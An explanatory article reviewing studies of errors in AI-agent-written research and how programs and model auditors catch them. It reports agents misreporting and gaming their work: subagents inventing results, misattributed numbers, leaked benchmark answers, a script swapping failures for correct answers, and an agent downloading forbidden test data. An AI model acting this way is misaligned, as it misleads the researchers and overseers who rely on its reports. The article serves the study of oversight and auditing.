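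Lee and colleagues also read the traces of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work, and one of these cases was a silent bug. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two values of a setting called $n_k$, but the script that launched the experiments included only one value. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. With invented names, the mistake looks like this:

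```python
runs = [(family, 7) for family in families]    # launcher: n_k = 6 is missing

# Wrong: checks the launcher's own list
assert all(finished(r) for r in runs)

# Right: checks the original plan
planned = [(family, n) for family in families for n in (6, 7)]
assert all(finished(r) for r in planned)
```

The checking program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on this program in its later reviews.

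### Passing most criteria or all of them

A submission passes the integrity gate only if it meets every criterion. Lee and colleagues also report how many submissions met at least 90% of the criteria:

| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Papers meeting at least 90% | Papers meeting all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
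| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 |

There were about 18 integrity criteria per paper, so small differences in the first column become large ones in the last. An agent with a 98% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria, independently of the others, would meet all of them in about 70% of its papers ($0.98^{18} \approx 0.70$). At 90% per criterion, it would do so in 15% of papers, and at 65%, in almost none.

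Six of the nine agents never reached the 90% threshold, which allows one failure among the 18 criteria. On average, those six failed a third or more of the criteria. Small errors are therefore not the main reason for the low pass rate, although an otherwise careful paper can fail the strict gate for claiming ten seeds instead of nine.

Newer models did much better. None of Claude Opus 5's papers passed the gate, while four of Opus 5.5's did, and the number for OpenAI's agents rose from six with GPT-5.6 Sol to eleven with GPT-6 Astra. The median run took 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5 hours for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but run length had no clear relationship with integrity once Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for differences between agents and tasks.

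### The best-scoring agent was also the judge

GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own. Lee and colleagues chose it because its verdicts were more repeatable. When they had it grade 52 submissions four times each, its decision on the integrity gate stayed the same for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. This consistency doesn't rule out a bias toward its own submissions.

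Lee and colleagues also compared the judge's assessments with those of the scientists, who each read three agent-written follow-ups to their own paper. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' assessments of whether a follow-up had met its goal. But Lee and colleagues didn't ask the scientists about integrity, so this comparison doesn't validate the integrity gate, which most submissions failed.

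To test the gate, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest integrity failures in work by OpenAI's agents, more in work by Anthropic's, and the most in work by the open-weight models. Favoritism by GPT-6 Astra is therefore unlikely to explain all of the OpenAI agents' lead. The overall pass rate is much less certain, and nobody has established which judge grades more like a human expert.

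The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built to trace numbers gives some further evidence, since it doesn't use a language model. It confirmed a source for 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other agents. These figures are minimums because the program misses many numbers that people can trace. It also covered only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers.

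The judge scored Claude Opus 5.5 almost as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the program confirmed only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge checks a few headline numbers per paper, which Opus 5.5 usually gets right, and skips most of the others.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Of the 256 numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled by hand, 45 were settings or extraction errors instead of results. Of the remaining 211, 158 had a proper source and 6 had no source in the files. The other 47 were misattributed, meaning they came from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

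Those six are not necessarily fabricated. Some appear to come from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

The table shows some of the misattributed numbers:

| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| 0.9992 as the fidelity (closeness to the ideal result) of the new method | The fidelity of the baseline |
| 0.045 as the error of the new method | A standard deviation from another experiment |
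| 0.144 as the error of the control | The error of a different version of the model |
| 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum gates | A running time of 1.57 seconds |

In another paper, the agent reported a result of 0.1000 for a model that encodes sensor data. The value appears 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting, and the annotators found no result that matched the agent's claim.

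The consequences depend on which numbers the agent mixes up. If the paper reports the baseline's 0.9992 as the new method's result, the comparison between the two is invalid, even though the code may have run both correctly.

The raw counts don't show how common misattribution is, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately oversampled numbers that their program had confirmed. Their weighted figures allow a rough estimate. In the eight papers they set aside for the final test, the program confirmed 23% of the numbers, and about 95% of those confirmations were right. Of the numbers it could not confirm, 57% had a proper source. The total share with a proper source is then

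$$0.23 \times 0.95 + 0.77 \times 0.57 \approx 0.66$$

which leaves about a third without one. This estimate comes from 60 labeled results in eight papers, none of them by GPT-6 Astra, so it could be well off. The labels themselves seem fairly reliable, since two annotators agreed on 45 of 48 numbers. When the main annotator relabeled 20 earlier numbers, a quarter of the labels changed, always toward misattribution, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

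A reported number can also be misleading even when its source is correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, an evaluation by Owen for the research institute Epoch AI, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. After Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

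### Two rejected papers and the errors behind them

*Into the Unknown* relies on a model's judgment, while in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, human experts graded the two agent-written papers. The main agent in that study was Claude Opus 4.8. One paper's research question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other paper required a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

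The original authors gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The main problem was how the agents drew conclusions from small experiments. The agent working on the detector tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper claiming that no signal inside the model could beat detectors that ignore the model's internals. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "proof by example", because a few failed attempts can't rule out every other approach.

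Some invented numbers show why a small negative experiment proves so little. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working, and that a small experiment would detect a working method 30% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the method works falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.42$$

An agent that drops the method at this point has learned very little about it, even if the code has no errors and every number in the paper is correct.

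The reviews and logs also document several problems with code, data or reporting:

- Subagents, which the main agent had assigned parts of the work, invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check them and caught all five.
- A repeat of the detector experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding. The agent checked the statistics and found an error.
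- The main text of the detector paper describes one statistical test and the appendix another. Nguyen could not tell which had produced the results table.
- The same agent wrote its own version of a competing method whose code was public. Nguyen asked it to show that the two versions perform alike.
- The personality paper measured a trait mostly by counting words associated with it, after training the model on text typical of that trait. Its reviewer, David Africa, warned that this could exaggerate the effect.
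- The personality agent tested a rival method with the same training budget as its own only after an AI reviewer had rejected the draft. The fairer comparison overturned the paper's main claim.

The agents or their reviewers caught all of these errors, so the list can't show how many others remained. For example, the agent found the statistics error after a surprising result, and it might have missed an error that fit its expectations.

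Kirgis and colleagues read all the code that the agents committed, looking for attempts to hide or misrepresent results, and found none. They don't report a systematic search for leaks, faulty metrics or inactive seeds.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, including experiments that were too small. Still, the evidence covers only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which could have influenced the study's design or interpretation.

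### Agents that train models to behave better

Agents look much more capable when researchers can measure the goal directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known problems with language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, the agents devised training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks without making it much less capable.

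Anthropic, which published the study, measures a method's success by the share of the gap it closes between the original model's score and a perfect score. If a model starts at 60% and training raises it to 94%, the method has closed 34 of 40 points, or 85%. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, and human researchers closed 20%.

A high benchmark score could be the result of leakage, a faulty scorer or luck, so it matters how the researchers tested the agents' methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used three further tests:

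- They measured the trained models on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for. A method that had merely memorized the target benchmarks' questions should do poorly there.
- They ran longer simulated conversations with Petri, an open-source tool that looks for misbehavior over several turns. An error in a benchmark's answer parser, for example, would probably not carry over to Petri.
- They applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, where a method that had worked only through a quirk of the original model would be likely to fail.

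The best methods passed all three tests, so silent bugs are unlikely to explain the improvements. An error shared by all three could still distort the size of the improvements.

The tests support the comparison with human researchers less strongly. The agents reached 85% by testing and revising their methods over many rounds. If the human ideas went through fewer rounds, some of the difference would come from the agents' extra attempts, as with the baselines that had fewer tries at each problem.

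The study also can't show how often the agents' experiments contained bugs, because its main results concern the best methods. An agent might produce many faulty experiments before finding one good method. That may be acceptable to a researcher who wants only the method, as long as the final tests are independent of the search. It would be a bigger problem in work like the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, where the agent also has to decide what would count as evidence.

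### How human papers compare

Human researchers make many errors too. In the largest count that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite, Nuijten and colleagues checked about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers published between 1985 and 2013. They used statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. About half the papers had at least one p-value that did not match the statistics reported with it.

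That doesn't mean that psychologists make fewer errors than the agents, 84% of whose papers failed the integrity gate. Statcheck can find only contradictions within a paper, while the judge in *Into the Unknown* could also compare the paper with its code and logs. A psychology paper that reported a correct set of statistics from the wrong experiment would pass statcheck, but misattributions of this kind were a common reason for the agents' papers to fail the gate.

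Lee and colleagues had no human-written versions of the follow-up papers they requested, so they couldn't compare the agents' papers with human ones. Most published papers couldn't be used for such a comparison anyway, because their authors don't release complete logs. The Princeton survey of leakage covers human authors, but it collects known cases, so it can't show what share of all papers has leakage.

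Acceptance by a leading conference is a poor substitute for such a measurement. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, does not expect reviewers to verify every line. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated.

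A fair comparison between agents and humans therefore has to count human errors too. The available figures don't show whether an agent's experiment is more or less likely than a human's to contain a silent bug.

### Why there is no rate per experiment

It is tempting to combine these studies into a single figure, such as the share of agent-run experiments that contain a silent bug. But each study counted something else:

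| Source | What it examined | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 135 papers | At least one integrity criterion not met | 84% |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Numbers in 8 papers | No proper source | About a third |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 papers | Rejected by the original authors | 2 of 2 |
| EXP-Bench | 246 programs that ran | Unsuitable for the task, according to a model | 77% |
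| MLR-Bench | 10 tasks | Results based on synthetic or placeholder data | 8 of 10 |

Some of these problems are not silent bugs, because a paper can misattribute a number or draw a conclusion that goes too far even when the code is correct. Many silent bugs would also go uncounted. If the agent in the probe example split the answers at random, described the split accurately and copied the score correctly, its paper could match its code and logs even though memorization had badly inflated the score.

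Even if every integrity failure were a silent bug, a rate per paper would not give a rate per experiment. Suppose each of a paper's $n$ experiments has an independent chance $b$ of containing a bug. The share of papers with at least one is

$$1-(1-b)^n$$

If that share is 84%, $b$ is about 17% for papers with 10 experiments and about 4.5% for papers with 40. The calculation is even less reliable because the experiments in a paper share code, so one bug can affect all of them.

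The judges' own errors add further uncertainty. If a judge flags a share $r$ of faulty experiments and a share $f$ of correct ones, the share it flags overall is

$$br + (1-b)f$$

Suppose the judge flags 20% of experiments. If it flags 90% of the faulty ones ($r$) and 5% of the correct ones ($f$), about 18% of experiments are faulty. If it flags only half of the faulty ones and none of the correct ones, 40% are faulty. None of these studies measured both $r$ and $f$ for silent bugs.

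The tasks and models differ as well. EXP-Bench and MLR-Bench tested models from 2024 and 2025, and *Into the Unknown* found large differences between models released within months of each other. To learn its own agents' error rate, a laboratory would need to have experts read and rerun the code from a random sample of their experiments, and repeat this when it changes models.

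## Checks made by programs and by other models

Having experts read and rerun every experiment would use up much of the time that agents save. Programs and other models can do part of the checking instead. There are three kinds of automated check:

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check, such as an assertion | Values or files, and a rule that somebody wrote | Pass or fail | Any fault that breaks no rule |
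| Pattern detector | Source code and a list of known mistakes | Warnings about particular lines | Mistakes that are not on the list or that depend on the data |
| Model auditor | Whatever the researcher supplies, such as the paper, code and logs | Written findings, which can differ from one reading to the next | Faults that the evidence doesn't show, and some that it does |

### Matching numbers to their sources

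The line of code described earlier, which stops the probe experiment if a scenario appears on both sides of the split, is a fixed check. It takes almost no compute and gives no false alarms. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and an agent that doesn't identify the paraphrases as a problem won't write it.

A provenance check is a fixed check that compares a reported number with the recorded output it is said to come from. The simplest version searches the agent's files for the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepts 87–95% of misattributed numbers, because a misattributed number is in the files by definition.

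Their own program therefore also compares words. It takes the set of words $C$ around the number in the paper and the set of words $E$ in the label and file path of each matching value, and calculates a score:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

If $C$ has nine words, $E$ has four and they share three, the score is $3/(\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{9})$, or about 0.32. The program requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with ten wrong values close to the reported one (for 0.4583, they range from 0.4573 to 0.4593) and confirms the number only if the reported value scores higher than all ten. This guards against false matches in files with so many similar numbers that almost any value would match.

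In one paper, for example, the agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. A results file contained the value 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`. This value scored 0.38, and none of the wrong values scored as well.

Human annotators agreed with 78 of the program's 85 confirmations, so a researcher can use it to decide which numbers need no further tracing. The program also fails to confirm many properly sourced numbers, so an unconfirmed number isn't necessarily an error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the same evidence to Claude Opus 5.5, which recognized more of the properly sourced numbers than the program did but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

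The search is easier if the agent has to name its sources. In CrossAudit, the auditing system that Dong studied, each number in a report comes with the name of a file and a quotation from it, and a program checks that they match. Dong tested this on 74 correct scientific programs, each packaged with a log, a results file and a short report, and made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies, the report, results file and log were inconsistent with one another. In the other 25, all three contained the same wrong value, which was either a thousand times too large or off by 5%.

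The provenance check flagged all 49 contradictions and none of the 25 consistent errors. A model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code. In one case it calculated that a quantity should be 1 where the report gave 1000. Two of the 23 flags were based on wrong calculations. The auditor could work out results this way because the programs' outputs were single numbers or short lists, but no auditor could calculate by hand the score of a probe trained on 800 answers.

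The auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 correct packages. Eight of these flags pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident, such as a wrong unit label. If he had not read the flags one by one, he would have counted all 12 as false alarms.

Dong, an independent researcher and the only author, again left the analysis to his Claude agent. No human rated any of the findings, so any judgment of whether a particular finding was sound is a model's opinion. The counts of 49, 25 and 23 don't depend on such ratings, because Dong planted the faults and had registered the study's design in advance.

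### Running the code again

Re-execution runs the program a second time and compares the output with the report. It can expose a number that the code never produced, including one that somebody has written consistently into every file. In Dong's study it missed four faults because of the way the comparison handled very small numbers. NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical work, has a function that treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than about 0.00000001:

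```python
np.allclose(2.0e-9, 2.1e-9)           # True, despite a 5% difference
np.allclose(2.0e-9, 2.1e-9, atol=0)   # False
```

More seriously, rerunning a faulty program reproduces the fault. If the agent split the probe's answers at random with a fixed seed, a second run will print the same inflated score, and the check will pass.

Provenance checks have the same weakness. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Agents once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends a model too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A provenance check can miss this kind of mistake because the numbers can match their files exactly.

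### Searching code for known mistakes

Pattern detectors look for specific mistakes in the code. Samsonau's scicode-lint has 66 patterns, each with a question that a language model answers about a file of code. For example, the question about scaling data before splitting it into training and test sets describes the mistake and lists exceptions, such as averages loaded from a configuration file. Claude models wrote the questions, and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, answers them on the researcher's own GPU. A full scan of one file takes one to three minutes.

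The tool's accuracy was 97.7% on test files written for the patterns. Its precision was 62% (85 of 137 warnings were valid) on code from 38 published papers that Samsonau used to refine the questions, and 54% on papers he had set aside. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the warnings were valid, so the precision figures are uncertain.

Samsonau attributes the drop to the difference between tidy test files and real code. Part of the drop may also have occurred because real mistakes are rare. The 38 papers supplied 119 files, and 66 questions about each file gave 7,854 answers. Only 52 of those answers, less than 1%, were invalid or uncertain warnings, but they made up more than a third of all warnings.

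Precision was worst where it matters most. Of 21 warnings about critical mistakes, such as data leakage, only 5 were valid. Samsonau also ran the tool on notebooks from Kaggle that people had already checked for leaks, with these results:

- It found every case of leakage through preprocessing, with 65% precision.
- It found 18% of the cases in which a notebook used the same test set repeatedly, with 80% precision.
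- It found none of the cases in which training and test data overlapped.

The tool was therefore best at finding leaks such as scaling data before splitting it, which is usually harmless, and it mostly missed leaks that inflate scores more. Older tools that trace how data moves through a program are more accurate for the few types of leakage they cover. Samsonau cites one with 93% precision.

Some mistakes aren't visible in the code. The line that splits the probe's answers at random is wrong only because the answers are paraphrases of 200 scenarios, and it would be correct for 1,000 unrelated answers. A detector given one code file without the data can't identify this mistake.

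In 24 of the 32 papers with suitable files, scicode-lint gave at least one warning that the judge confirmed. A confirmed warning doesn't necessarily mean that a paper's results were wrong, because the patterns also cover slow loops and settings that make a run hard to repeat.

### Why most flags can be false

The same arithmetic applies to every check that makes mistakes. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 results, of which 100 are faulty. With 80% recall, it flags 80 of the faulty results. Its false-positive rate is 20%, so it also flags 180 of the 900 correct ones. It flags 260 results in total (26%), and only 80 of those (31%) are actually faulty.

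In general, if a share $b$ of results is faulty, the recall is $r$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}$$

The auditor is still useful. Of the 740 results it didn't flag, 20 are faulty, so the error rate among them is 2.7% instead of 10%. But someone has to check 260 results to find 80 faulty ones. If only 2% of the results were faulty, the same auditor would flag 212 results to find 16 faulty ones.

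A laboratory therefore needs both rates to estimate how much work an auditor will create. High recall alone means little, because an auditor that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

### What the auditor gets to read

How well an auditor performs depends heavily on the evidence it receives. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for the four problems they had studied in AI scientist systems, including data leakage. The model's verdicts were right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

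The logs helped most with problems caused by the agent's choices, such as which dataset to use or which run to report. The code helped with faulty implementations and evaluations that didn't match the description. In the probe example, the code would reveal the random split even if the paper didn't mention it, but only the logs would reveal the runs that the agent had discarded.

Newer models can do much better, but only with a full trace. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that records every step, along with an auditor that can search those records. They took 50 claims from a project that classifies variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965 when it had the full trace and 0.268 when it had only the report.

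An auditor would have an F1 of 0.96 if it found 24 of the 25 altered claims and raised one false alarm, and 0.28 if it found only 4 and raised none. Flagging all 50 claims would give 0.67, so without the trace the auditor must have missed most of the altered ones.

The trace also has to be easy to search. Queen and colleagues repeated the test with traces from two other agent systems, and the auditors did worse. With one system, a report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only 3 of 6 auditors noticed, because the dataset summary pointed to another file for the correct value. With the other, a report left out a warning that the same validation set was used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was spread across several experiments.

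Queen and colleagues developed DiscoveryAgent themselves, and its auditor had an interface designed for DiscoveryAgent's records, so the comparison with other systems may favor it. Every altered claim contradicted the trace. If the agent had computed a wrong number and reported it accurately, the auditor would have had no contradiction to find. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't measure scientific correctness.

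They also planted errors in a paper and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers who could question the auditor found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, while four who had only the paper and the code found one in total. The groups are tiny, but the difference is large. More than half of the problems the first group reported matched no planted error, and the study doesn't establish how many of those were real.

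One audit in the same project found an error that nobody had planted. The research agent had downloaded held-out test data despite instructions to avoid it. The auditor identified the round in which this happened, and the team repeated the work from an earlier checkpoint.

### Agents that review one another

The experiment with 936 agents tested what reviewers can learn from a paper's text. According to Maier, agents that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these discussed the weakness. The reviewers apparently reacted to the mention of a problem, whether or not it had been corrected.

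Running code was a better way to find out which criticisms mattered. An agent turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 (about half) overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 (a fifth) of the 120 minor ones. The reviewers' labels were therefore informative, but they often didn't match a criticism's effect on the conclusion.

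According to the preprint's summary, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, "executing code and data caught flaws missed by text-only AI review". The two tests Maier describes don't measure how large that advantage is, because one counts flaws found in 16 drafts and the other counts criticisms that held up. A direct comparison would require giving both kinds of reviewer the same drafts.

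Reading code may provide much of the benefit of running it. When the text-only reviewers were unavailable, an agent serving as a journal editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers, one prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found leaked benchmark answers. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

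### One auditor at several settings

Dong's studies of code show how much the same auditor's two error rates can vary. GPT-5.6 Terra audited programs written by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and hidden tests determined which programs were faulty.

For scientific code, Dong used single steps of larger research problems. At first, the task description opened with the whole problem. Over eight readings, the auditor flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes objecting that a single step didn't solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the description to make clear that the program only had to do one step. On the same programs, the share flagged fell to 72.8% for faulty programs and 36.0% for correct ones. The drop for correct programs is well established, but the drop for faulty programs was not statistically significant in one of two tests.

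Repeated readings have a similar effect. In a set of short general-purpose programs, the auditor flagged 10.7% of the faulty ones after one reading and 30.0% after eight, but after eight it had also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Recall was low partly because the programs had already passed a set of visible tests, so the easier bugs were gone.

In a third study, Dong planted faults in 140 small data tables and kept another 140 clean. Fixed rules based on the tables' documentation found 92 of the faulty tables with no false alarms. The auditor found 65 and flagged 4 clean ones. Together they found 112, because each caught some that the other missed. In one table, the auditor caught an impossible average radius of 1.6 picometers for three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometers, an error that somebody writing rules would be unlikely to anticipate. But the auditor found none of the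 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled the outcome column. In the probe example, the same fault would attach the deception labels to the wrong answers.

The table below shows what these rates would mean if 10% of the items were faulty.

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Items flagged | Flags that are right | Faults among unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General code, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 17% | 17% | 8.5% |
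| Scientific code, whole problem, 8 readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 71% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Scientific code, single step, 8 readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 40% | 18% | 4.5% |
| Scientific code, single step, 1 reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 24% | 26% | 5.0% |
| Data tables, fixed rules and auditor | 80.0% | 2.9% | 11% | 75% | 2.2% |

Rewriting the task description seems well worthwhile, because it cuts the number of flags almost in half and raises the error rate among unflagged programs only from 4.2% to 4.5%. Seven extra readings lower that rate from 5.0% to 4.5%, but they don't seem worthwhile because they increase the number of flags by two thirds.

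These figures are rough. Other researchers found that some of the scientific benchmark's tests reject correct programs, so a few of the "faulty" programs may be correct. Some of the flags on "correct" programs also pointed to real differences between the code and the task. Dong examined only 20 of those flags and didn't establish how many were justified.

### 99% of known errors

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested language models on economics papers that evaluate government policies. Its benchmark, CRED, measures recall, the share of errors from a fixed catalogue of types that a model finds. Recall was about 30% for the first reasoning models, eighteen months earlier. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

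The 99% recall applies to papers with a single known error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and many of the agent-written papers in *Into the Unknown* had several kinds of problem at once. They also measured precision on an older model, Codex 5.5, so the benchmark doesn't show how many false alarms the model with 99% recall raises. If 10% of papers were faulty and that model flagged 2% of the correct ones, 85% of its flags would be right. That share would fall to 18% if it flagged half of the correct ones.

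Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the models' confidence scores too unreliable to use for deciding when a paper needs no human review, so the scores can't be relied on to identify false alarms.

Errors that occur naturally may also be harder to find than those in a benchmark. Dong cites two studies of real errors. In Son and colleagues (2025), no model found more than 21.1% of errors serious enough to require a published correction. In Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), the best models found 46.7% of discrepancies between papers and their code. Both studies predate Codex 5.6 Sol, so some of the gap between their results and 99% is probably due to improvements in models. Testing the newest models on naturally occurring errors would show how much.

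### Whether a second model misses the same faults

Suppose two auditors each have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and a result counts as flagged if either of them flags it. If their mistakes are independent, the pair will miss 4% of the faults ($0.2 \times 0.2$) but flag 36% of the correct results. If they always miss the same faults, the pair will still miss 20%, the same as one auditor alone.

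Many people expect models from the same company to miss the same things, and CrossAudit does not let a model audit code written by a model from the same company. Dong tested this rule by having Claude Haiku 4.5 audit its own scientific programs. With the single-step description, Haiku found 25.9% of the faulty programs in eight readings and flagged 18.0% of the correct ones. GPT-5.6 Terra found 61.7% of the faulty programs in one reading and flagged a similar 19.8% of the correct ones. Haiku may have found fewer because it was auditing its own programs, or because it is a weaker auditor in general.

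On the general-purpose programs, a stronger Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, found far fewer faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra when only findings it graded as serious enough to block the code were counted. When any finding counted, it found more (59.1% against 34.5%) but also raised more false alarms.

A more direct test is whether two auditors miss the same programs. With the single-step description, GPT-5.6 Terra missed 22 of the 81 faulty scientific programs and Haiku missed 60. Both missed 19 of the same programs, compared with about 16 expected if their misses were unrelated ($22 \times 60/81$). With the whole-problem description, both missed 7, compared with an expected 6. Some overlap beyond chance is normal because some faults are harder for any auditor, so these results show little sign of a shared blind spot. But the numbers are small, and the test covers only one pair of models.

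Auditors can also miss the same fault because they all lack the necessary information. In the study of general-purpose code, the first three auditors missed the faults in 57 of the 110 faulty programs on every reading. Two models judged that in 44 of these cases, the task description left unclear what the program should do. If nobody has told the auditors that the deception probe must work on new scenarios, all of them may likewise accept the random split. A clearer description would then help more than another auditor. When automated gates let the wrong program through for 384 readings, the reviewing model also missed the mistake.

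Maier describes an experiment with 936 agents, about two thirds of which ran on Claude models. He reports that agents from the same model family shared blind spots. Even many favorable reviews are weak evidence if they all come from one model.

Additional reviews also help only if somebody acts on them. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues consulted several AI review tools. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that when the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts. CrossAudit doesn't let the agent decide which findings to act on. It blocks the work if a fixed check fails, whatever the auditor concludes. If only the auditor finds a serious problem, CrossAudit either blocks the work or sends the finding to a person.

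## Checks a researcher makes and what they cost in time

Automated checks leave some findings for a person to decide, and a new experiment may have no automated checks at all. A researcher can still test the result in several ways, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | What it can expose in the probe example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a trivial baseline | A probe with 90% accuracy that flags nothing | Inflated scores that beat the baseline |
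| Train on shuffled labels | Features or layers chosen using test labels | A column that gives the answer away |
| Read random raw records | Verdicts that the parser misread | Rare faults, and faults in the split |
| Recompute the score from saved predictions | Wrong positive class, dropped answers, a number from another run | Anything that went wrong before the predictions |
| Read the split and scoring code | Paraphrases on both sides of the split | Damaged data files |
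| Reimplement the critical part | A method that differs from the one requested | A misunderstanding that both versions share |

The order of the checks is an estimate, because sources rarely give times. Reiter recommends spending an hour or two looking through samples of the data, the model's outputs and the evaluation results. From experience, he expects this to catch many bugs but not all. He also mentions a project that reproduced experiments from five papers and found bugs, errors in reporting or similar problems in all five.

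### Baselines and shuffled labels

The simplest baseline labels every answer honest and gets 90% accuracy, so a researcher who sees 91% for the probe knows to ask for its recall. Another baseline ignores the activations and gives each test answer the most common label among its paraphrases in the training data:

```python
guess = [majority(y_train[scenario_train == s]) for s in scenario_test]
```

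If the agent split the answers at random and the model lies consistently within a scenario, this lookup is right almost every time. A probe that does no better provides no evidence that the activations reveal deception. If the agent splits by scenario instead, the lookup has no labels to copy.

For the shuffled-label check, the researcher shuffles the labels before the program's first step and reruns everything. The labels are now unrelated to the activations, so the probe's AUC should fall to about 50%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because most answers are honest, so a probe that flags up to 10% of answers at random still classifies 82–90% of all answers correctly.

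If the agent picks the best of 30 layers by test score, that layer's AUC will tend to be above 50% even when the labels are meaningless. With a standard error of 6.8 points, the best of 30 independent scores would average about 64%. The real figure would be lower because neighboring layers resemble one another.

The way the researcher shuffles also matters:

```python
# Answers are sorted by scenario
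y1 = rng.permutation(y)                               # one answer at a time
y2 = rng.permutation(y.reshape(200, 5)).reshape(-1)   # whole scenarios
```

Shuffling answers one at a time breaks the link between paraphrases of the same scenario, so a probe that memorizes scenarios drops to chance and the researcher wrongly concludes that the split is sound. Shuffling whole scenarios keeps each group of five labels together, so with a random split the memorizing probe still scores high, which reveals the leak.

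Neither version exposes a leaking column such as `judge_score`, because that column matches the original labels, not the shuffled ones. One shuffled run is also weak evidence, because even if the answers are independent, a probe that is only guessing reaches an AUC of 60% about 7% of the time. The average of 20 shuffles is much more reliable, and the extra runs need hardly any of the researcher's attention.

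### How many records to read

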